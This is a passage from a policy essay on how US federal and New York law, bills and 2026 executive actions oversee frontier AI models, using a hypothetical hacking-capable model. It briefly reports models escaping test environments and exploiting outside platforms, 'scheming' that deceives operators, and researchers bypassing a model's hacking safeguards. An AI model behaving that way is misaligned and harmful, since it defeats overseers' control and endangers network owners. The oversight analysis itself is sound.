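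Their wording is also vague. It covers research aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which is nearly as loose as the definition of superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill. The vagueness matters less here because a company that met the definition would face supervision rather than dissolution. A more practical worry, raised by the case of Silicon Valley Bank, is that supervisors with authority to examine everything in a company can spend their time on minor faults. A law for AI developers should therefore specify which risks take priority.

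### New York's office

New York has adopted part of this approach. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates an office for frontier AI inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the department gains direct authority over large AI developers, including those outside finance.

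The Act's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. This combines a test of the model with a test of the company, which Ball and Ramakrishnan regard as a sensible intermediate step. These companies must publish a safety framework and file ownership and business information with the office. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger. The office will oversee compliance and publish annual reports from 2028, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

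The office can also write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that the amended Act gives the department broad enforcement authority. In February, before the amendment, the law firm Mintz (2026) wrote that the state's attorney general would enforce the civil penalties, so companies may have to deal with both the department and the attorney general.

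The department is a reasonable home for the office. It has licensed virtual-currency businesses since 2015, and its 2017 cybersecurity rules already require financial firms to report serious incidents within 72 hours. But its examiners specialize in banks and insurers, so the office will have to recruit AI specialists. The office will also not be independent of politics, because the governor appoints the department's head with the state senate's consent and can dismiss them.

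Congress could also take away much of the office's work through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would stop states for three years from enforcing laws specifically about AI model development. The RAISE Act would be among the laws most affected.

The example model's developer meets both of New York's tests. If the Act had been in force throughout, the company would have needed a published framework covering internal deployment and would have to publish a report on the model's risks by the release date. But the discovery that the model can attack networks would probably not count as a critical safety incident, because most of the listed incidents require actual harm and none of the others covers this kind of test result. The office might therefore learn of the ability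 only from the company's report on the day of release.

Even if the office found out sooner, it could not hold back the model, because the Act does not require anyone's approval for a release. The maximum penalty for a repeated violation is $3 million, which the developer earns in about 80 minutes.

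## Licensing and testing offices: the Senate bills of 2024 and 2025

New York's office cannot hold back a model, but two Senate bills proposed giving a federal department a role before release. The first, from 2024, would have created an office in the Commerce Department that could forbid a model's release. The second, from 2025, is still before Congress and would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. Both bills cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which excludes some of the most capable models of 2026.

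### A review office in the Commerce Department

Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on 19 December 2024 with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. The bill lapsed when the congressional session ended two weeks later.

The bill gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to open an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, with a budget of $50 million. The President would appoint the head, an under secretary with experience in national security, with the Senate's consent. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on pay. Eight other bodies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each have to lend it at least one employee for a year or more.

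The bill covered general-purpose models above the threshold and models designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear science or computer security. The office could require tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, so it could not make a developer test whether a model deceives its operators.

Under Romney's bill, the office would design the test and the developer would run it. The test would compare what people can do with the model against what they could do without any model covered by the bill. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to measure the difference. Novices simulate the main steps of making a biological weapon, some with the model and some without, and the assessors compare their success rates.

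The developer would then notify the under secretary and send in the results. The under secretary could open a review of up to 90 days and demand further material. If the developer had not done enough to reduce one of the five dangers, the under secretary could forbid the release but would have to explain why. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, each of which could take another 90 days.

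This was a veto rather than a licence, because the developer could go ahead if the office did nothing. The developer had to submit its results before releasing the model, but the bill did not expressly make it wait for the review to finish. A ban on day 90 would be useless if the company had published the weights on day 30. The Commerce Secretary could have closed this gap through regulations on timing, which the bill allowed.

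Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model could go to prison for up to ten years. The under secretary would impose fines of up to $1 million a day for other breaches, although under *Jarkesy* a developer might have been able to demand a jury trial before paying.

The bill was also meant to help the office find developers through their suppliers. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have had to check the identity of foreign customers. Owners of data centres capable of 10^20 operations per second would have had to report the centres' locations. At full speed, such a data centre performs 10^26 operations in less than 12 days, so the office would have known where a company could train a covered model.

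### A testing programme in the Energy Department

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The White House was warning at the time that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). The two senators had proposed licences from an independent body in 2023, but their new bill is more modest. It would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to start a testing programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

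The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its purpose. It imposes duties on anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system, including a company that is taking steps to begin a training run. The department could therefore question a company long before it releases a system.

The developer would have to hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request, along with details of its design and training. Romney's office would mainly have received the developer's own results. Government testers could use the weights to run the model themselves and retrain it to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. But a foreign intelligence service might steal the department's copy, and the bill sets no security standard for protecting it.

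The tests would cover a much wider range of dangers than those in Romney's bill. The bill lists loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators. It also lists significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. No laboratory can test for this erosion, because a model's effect on jobs, for example, depends on how many employers use it and for what.

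The definition of loss of control includes any behaviour that goes against an operator's instructions, so a model that writes 600 words when asked for 500 would qualify. The loose wording does little harm while the tests lead only to a report, but Congress should tighten it before attaching a ban to it.

Testers would have to attack each model's safeguards at least as skilfully as real attackers are likely to. The programme would also arrange classified assessments by outside experts where feasible. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks found.

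### Whether a bad result can stop a release

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill bars a developer from releasing a model only if the developer has failed to take part in the programme or to supply material the department requested. It sets no standard for the model to meet and gives nobody the power to reject one, so a bad test result alone could not stop a release. The department could recommend ways to contain a danger, but the developer would not have to follow them.

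Some press coverage made the bill sound stricter than it is. Nextgov reported that a model could not go on sale until it met "required safety criteria", but the bill contains no such criteria. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, is closer to the text and describes a duty to submit product information before release.

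The main uncertainty is what "participate" means, because the bill does not define it. If it means completing the tests, the department could delay a release indefinitely, since the bill sets no deadline for testing. If it means only enrolling and answering requests, a developer could release its model before the tests were finished. The department might also argue that a developer who rejects its safety advice is not participating. A court would probably disagree, because the major questions doctrine requires Congress to grant such a large power clearly.

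A developer that broke these rules would pay at least $1 million a day. Romney's bill had set that amount as the maximum. The developer of the example model earns about $55 million a day, so the minimum fine would hardly deter it. The later bill sets no upper limit, but it does not specify who would decide the amount.

### The plan for permanent oversight

The tests are meant to help Congress design a stronger system later. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, and update it every year. In the plan, the Secretary would recommend safety standards and requirements for certification and licensing, consider whether a new office or agency should enforce them, and propose automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing.

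The programme would separately prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. One listed option is "potential nationalization", a government takeover of the technology or the companies.

Gathering evidence first is reasonable, because Congress has little test data of its own to base a licensing standard on. But the first plan would be based on less than a year of testing, and Congress would then have to pass another law before anyone could hold back a dangerous model. If Congress had passed the bill on the day the senators introduced it, the plan would have been due in September 2026, the month Sanders and Casar announced their ban.

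The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. The programme may return in another bill, since a longer draft from Senator Blackburn's office reuses two of this bill's section headings.

### Energy or Commerce

The best reason to choose the Energy Department is that some tests require secret knowledge. An examiner has to know how to build a nuclear weapon to judge whether a model's advice would help someone build one. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the American nuclear stockpile, and in 2024 it began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks.

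The department also has the staff and the computers. Its 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, an earlier bill about the department's own use of AI. Their classified supercomputers already run simulations for the nuclear stockpile. Because the department is used to guarding weapon designs, it is also a better place than most to keep a copy of a model's weights.

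The choice is risky because the same bill gives the Energy Department "a leading role" in making the most of AI for security, science and energy. In 2025 the department offered some of its land for AI data centres, and President Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI. The department would therefore be examining companies whose products it wants to use. The old Atomic Energy Commission, whose promotional work the department inherited in 1977, was in a similar position.

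Secrecy would also prevent outside researchers from checking a classified test, and it might keep other developers from learning of a fault that affected their models too. The bill requires reports to the developers and to Congress, but not to the public.

The Commerce Department already houses CAISI, a small office, and controls exports of advanced chips. Its drawback is that it also has to promote American business. In a framework published in April 2024, Romney and three of his co-sponsors considered Commerce, the Energy Department, a coordinating body and a new agency. In their bill, they chose Commerce and tried to bring in Energy's expertise by borrowing one or two of its employees, though so few people cannot replace a laboratory.

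It would probably be better to let the Department of Energy's laboratories run the classified tests and have another body decide what to do about the results. The examiners would then have less reason to worry about how a bad result might affect their department's own AI projects. The deciding body would need access to the classified evidence so that it could check the laboratories' conclusions.

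### The example model at two sizes

At 2×10^26 operations, the example model is above the threshold in both bills. Under Romney's bill, the developer would have to run the official test before release. That test covers cyber risks, so it should reveal that the model can attack networks unaided. The under secretary would probably open a review, which could last 60 days beyond the planned release date. Unless regulations made the developer wait, it could release the model on day 30 and risk a later ban. The developer might also win approval without removing the ability, by showing that its safeguards prevent misuse.

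Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could ask for the weights and test results during the two months of internal deployment, or earlier. Its testers would presumably confirm the ability and report it as a threat to critical infrastructure. The developer could still release the model on day 30 if it had done whatever the bill's requirement to "participate" involves.

Both bills define deployment as giving someone access to the model outside the developer's custody, so neither restricts the developer's own use of it. That omission looks more serious now than when the senators wrote the bills. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

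Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same incident was reportable in the European Union, but warns that future incidents may not be.

If the developer had trained the same model with 8×10^25 operations, neither bill would apply. The developer would have the same revenue and the model could attack the same networks, but the developer would not have to notify anyone, run the official test or hand over the weights. It could release the model on day 30 without either department knowing what the model could do.

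### How the threshold stopped working

The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to report models above it. It was about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute, so it was meant for the next generation of models. According to the Murphy Institute's *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, some lawmakers saw it as the level at which AI might help create weapons of mass destruction or carry out catastrophic cyberattacks.

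That assumption has not held. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that Anthropic's count includes the later stages of training, which a developer might leave out to reach such a figure. A reply to that post points out that the company's strongest models may still have used more.

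This can happen because training methods improve. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A developer that needed 2×10^26 operations to train the example model could then train an equally capable one a year later with about 7×10^25. The second model would be just as dangerous but would fall below the threshold.

Romney's baseline would make the problem worse. It measured danger against what a person could do without a *covered* model, and that person could presumably use any model below the threshold. Once a smaller model could attack networks, a larger one with the same ability would seem to add little risk. The data centre reports would also miss more, because a centre half the reportable size could perform 8×10^25 operations in under 19 days at full speed.

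Neither bill makes the number easy to change. Under Romney's bill, the Commerce Secretary would recommend changes to Congress every two years. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition at any time, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution and either the President signed it or Congress overrode a veto. Congress could instead let a new definition take effect unless Congress voted it down.

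A lower threshold would help for a while. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills often use a high training threshold. The 10^25 threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill would cover both versions of the example model. But if the compute needed fell by two-thirds a year, a threshold ten times lower would delay the problem by only about two years, and it would also cover many harmless models.

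### Capability, spending and revenue

The most direct alternative is to cover models based on what they can do. A rule for models that can attack networks unaided would cover the example model at either size. But someone, usually the developer, has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies to it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, warned that capability tests were not on track to fill the role such rules give them.

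It is especially hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Developers often justify a release by showing that a model fails tests a dangerous one would pass. The post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that there are fewer and fewer tests that the best models still fail. A law could cover any model whose developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability, but it might soon cover nearly every new frontier model.

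Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model, however much computing it took. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a network.

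Spending and revenue are easier to check, because accountants already measure them. The example model's developer spent an average of $5 billion a year on AI, far above the $1 billion threshold Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for supervision, and its revenue is 40 times New York's minimum. Both measures would cover the company however efficiently it trained its models. But a test based on revenue alone would miss companies like Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024 that raised about $3 billion within a year without selling a product.

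A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several criteria for a company's size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, annual research spending above $500 million, more than 500 AI employees and training with more than 10^26 operations. The company would also have to control a system above a capability threshold set by a new state commission, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

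Covering only companies that meet both the spending and capability thresholds keeps large companies with harmless products out of the system, but the commission would first have to find out what each company's models can do. It would be better to apply the thresholds in sequence. Companies whose annual spending exceeds the first threshold would have to report and let officials test their models, including those used internally, and the test results would determine which models officials could hold back. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 House bill, uses several tiers.

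This would still miss a small company with a dangerous model. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. In November 2026 the state's advisers recommended baseline standards for all AI companies. Those would close the gap, but a start-up with ten employees cannot run the same tests as a company with $20 billion in revenue. The state could run a short screening test for small developers itself and require the full set of tests only for models that show a dangerous ability.

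## Licensing without a statute: the US government in 2026

While the Hawley and Blumenthal bill waited in committee, the executive branch began using its existing powers to influence which models could go on sale. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Bills such as the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would write comparable powers into law, but for now officials rely on export law, negotiation and a framework they refuse to publish.

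### The order of 2 June

President Trump cancelled a 21 May signing ceremony for an earlier version of the order behind that framework because he disliked the text and did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other outsiders could use it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the version Trump signed on 2 June allows 30.

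*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government early access. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model before the public does.

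The order has no compute threshold, so a developer cannot avoid it by training efficiently. However, its test concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into networks.

The order also includes a clause under which nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. This stops officials from citing that section as a source of licensing power but leaves their powers under other laws untouched, so it is narrower than the bar on licensing that the White House has described. Under another clause, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking the promise. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence.

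### How an export control stopped a release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable was released to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. According to a Reuters report carried in teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

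At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, could use either model. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

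The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for exports of sensitive civilian technology. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. The department can impose the requirement with an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Those sellers know their customers and can keep selling to the others, but Anthropic sold online access to people whose nationality it did not know, so a restriction on foreigners also cut off Americans.

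The legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter cited one power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and another to prevent diversion to foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks it. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) finds the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

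The main published account of those facts is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models, and all of them could write the same code, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever the letter denied them.

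On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available to the public again the next day, 19 days after the letter. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government early access to future models, prompt warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for government tests. The department had used an order to obtain much of what companies were supposed to provide voluntarily under the June framework.

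### Criteria, reasons, deadlines and appeals

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked what standard the department had applied, what evidence it had, who could restore access and by when. A licensing law would normally settle most of these matters before anyone applied.

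A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor can read in the NRC's regulations what it has to prove, but Anthropic had no published rule specifying which hacking abilities or safeguard weaknesses would make it lose the right to sell Fable. The members of Congress therefore also asked whether other models still on sale had the same ability, and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard.

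Anthropic did not get a full explanation afterwards either. In his letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described their evidence only verbally. A developer can hardly correct a fault, or show that there is none, without being told what the alleged fault is.

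Ordinary export licensing has more safeguards. The State, Defense and Energy departments can review an application, and the government normally has 90 days to decide it or refer any dispute to the President. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that an is-informed letter does not need the other departments' approval. No deadline required Lutnick to reconsider the letter.

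Challenging such a letter in court is hard. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the section that lets judges overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the statute. It can also appeal many decisions to the under secretary for export controls, but that official is unlikely to overrule a letter signed by the secretary.

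Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, did sue. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority but dropped the case once the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never decided whether the department could impose such controls again.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

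OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it showed officials the models' abilities before the launch and, at their request, began with a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that its strongest version, Sol, was below the "critical" level for hacking in its own safety rules. It objected to making this kind of arrangement permanent but went along with it because it thought this was the fastest way to a wide release.

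CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, then examined the models while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the models publicly on 9 July. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given OpenAI permission to launch. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

That was legally correct, since no statute would have stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's models off the market. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. That threat made the request close to a licence requirement.

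Officials finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. They presented it to a group of companies on 4 August but would not publish it. The framework is not classified, but one official said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives some details of the framework from people briefed on the text. The framework covers closed models, which people can use but not download, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day government review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of access.

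Models that anyone will be able to download are exempt, even before they are published. A developer could therefore avoid the review by releasing its model for anyone to download, the kind of release that is hardest to reverse.

Companies outside the meeting did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). A start-up could be competing with a trusted partner that had already used a new model for weeks. On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the list of participants and the legal basis, but not for the classified tests. It sued on 1 September after receiving nothing. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

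### CAISI and the agencies around it

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST develops measurements and voluntary standards, and the institute relied on NIST's general authority to do research. No statute gave the institute power over developers. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus towards national security and American competitiveness.

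For 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute, a fifth of what Romney's bill would have given a review office. In 2026 the export control bureau asked Congress for $301 million for enforcement. An office with the institute's budget depends on developers for help, such as the engineers OpenAI sent to Washington and the computing power Anthropic promised.

Because CAISI cannot require developers to submit models, it signs agreements with them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Under the newer agreements, its testers can examine a model before release with some safeguards removed, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. This lets them see what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. The testers can also work in classified settings. CAISI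 concentrates on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, and it evaluates foreign models too. In 2025 it found that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far easier to hijack than agents built on American models.

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June 2026, administration officials told it to stop issuing reports on models while they carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The instruction came during a dispute inside the White House over who should review models.

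The order gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. In practice, CAISI tested Fable's safeguards and GPT-5.6, and Kessler said it assesses models for the Commerce Department. The NSA's director decides which models the order covers, CAISI has the agreements with developers, and Kessler's bureau can restrict a release, so a developer that disagrees with the result may not know which of them to persuade.

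The Treasury also helps to run GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs. It began work in July, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provided no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in 2027. The clearinghouse also relies on temporary legal protections for companies to share information, and Congress let those protections lapse for about six weeks in 2025.

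### The Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration extended the voluntary approach from models to companies on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order issued that day told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, without changing the legal definition. The accord's title therefore does not refer to the machines that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

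On 3 December the White House task force set deadlines for implementing the Accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The auditors will therefore start up to a month before they have common standards to apply. They could use the time to learn how each company approves releases and protects its models, but they could not yet say whether a company had passed. They also have a conflict of interest, because an auditor that finds serious faults may lose its client. The Office of Thrift Supervision was lenient with Washington Mutual under similar pressure.

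The Accord is voluntary, so missing a deadline is not in itself an offence. The Federal Trade Commission could sue a company that misled customers about keeping its promises, but since *Slaughter* the President can dismiss the commissioners who would decide whether to sue. Officials could also stop buying a company's products or send it an export control letter. Defying such a letter can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million criminal fine for each violation. A company that misses a deadline has little way of knowing which of these responses to expect.

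### The argument over discretion

Speed is the best defence of this approach. The Commerce Department stopped Fable three days after its release, while the formal steps for an ordinary rule can take up to eight months. If a model gave criminals a new way to attack hospitals, waiting for a rule would be indefensible. Kessler said his bureau had acted on "our evaluation of the risks" and rejected the idea that more regulation necessarily meant more national security. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the control may have reflected a legitimate security concern, but also that it may have been misguided or disproportionate.

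Secrecy also has a purpose, because developers who knew the NSA's exact tests could train their models to do well on them without making the models safer, and a published test might teach attackers something. The approach is flexible as well. The NSA's director can change the threshold as models improve, while the 10^26 threshold in the Senate bills would stay fixed until Congress changed it. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the June order created the basic structure of a workable system but should have made it mandatory.

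Heath (2026) objects in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rule-making and accountability. Some people who don't want more regulation object too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*) that the administration was creating something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had.

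Critics also suspect favouritism. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk months before the June letter. Some observers saw the letter as a continuation of that dispute. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against that view, since it suggests officials were worried about powerful models from any company. But OpenAI could negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after a launch that the government had reportedly approved.

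Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Published criteria would help him prove that, and would also help companies show that they earned favourable decisions.

The argument for speed better supports sending a letter on the evening of 12 June than giving no public explanation for 19 days. The argument for secrecy applies to the NSA's tests, but not to the rules for choosing partners or the name of the official who decides. Congress could keep the emergency power but require written reasons within a few days, an expiry date and prompt review by a judge, who could see classified evidence in private.

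Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and it objected only to how the government had used that power. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, though a large developer can afford such tests more easily than its smaller rivals can.

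### The example model under the 2026 arrangements

The example model can attack computer networks unaided, so the NSA would probably class it as a covered frontier model, although the threshold is secret. The version trained with 8×10^25 operations would be covered for the same reason, even though neither Senate bill would apply to it.

A cooperative developer could hand over the model at once, giving the government the full 30 days before the planned release. But the order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, so giving them a preview would delay the public launch. During the review, the developer would have to limit its employees' use of the model. The framework would not have required the developer to tell anyone about the previous two months of internal deployment.

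The developer could instead decline to take part and release the model on day 30. The order sets no penalty for that, but the Commerce Department could send a letter like Anthropic's at any time. A letter sent during the two months of internal use would bar the developer's foreign employees from the model, which neither Senate bill would allow. The letter would not stop American employees from using the model, and the department would have to know the model existed to send one.

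After receiving a letter, the developer could legally keep selling to Americans if it could verify their nationality. Anthropic could not verify nationality at short notice, but a company with $20 billion in revenue could build a system to do so in advance. The department could then keep the model from foreigners but would have no clear power under export law to keep it from an American criminal.

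## The FRONTIER Act: private auditors and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model, but only with written reasons and time limits, which were missing when the department stopped Fable and Mythos. The bill would rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that the government licenses to assess AI developers, for routine oversight. Models would not need approval before release.

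Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first version at the start of June 2026 as part of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. They introduced the part on frontier models as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, then pressed for a committee vote in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also wanted to add wording on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Trahan's revision followed on 19 November.

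### An office in one line of definitions

The June draft would have given CAISI its own statute. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, and Congress would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Congress set aside up to a tenth of that for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to vote the money. CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large developers, and pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal pay scale allows.

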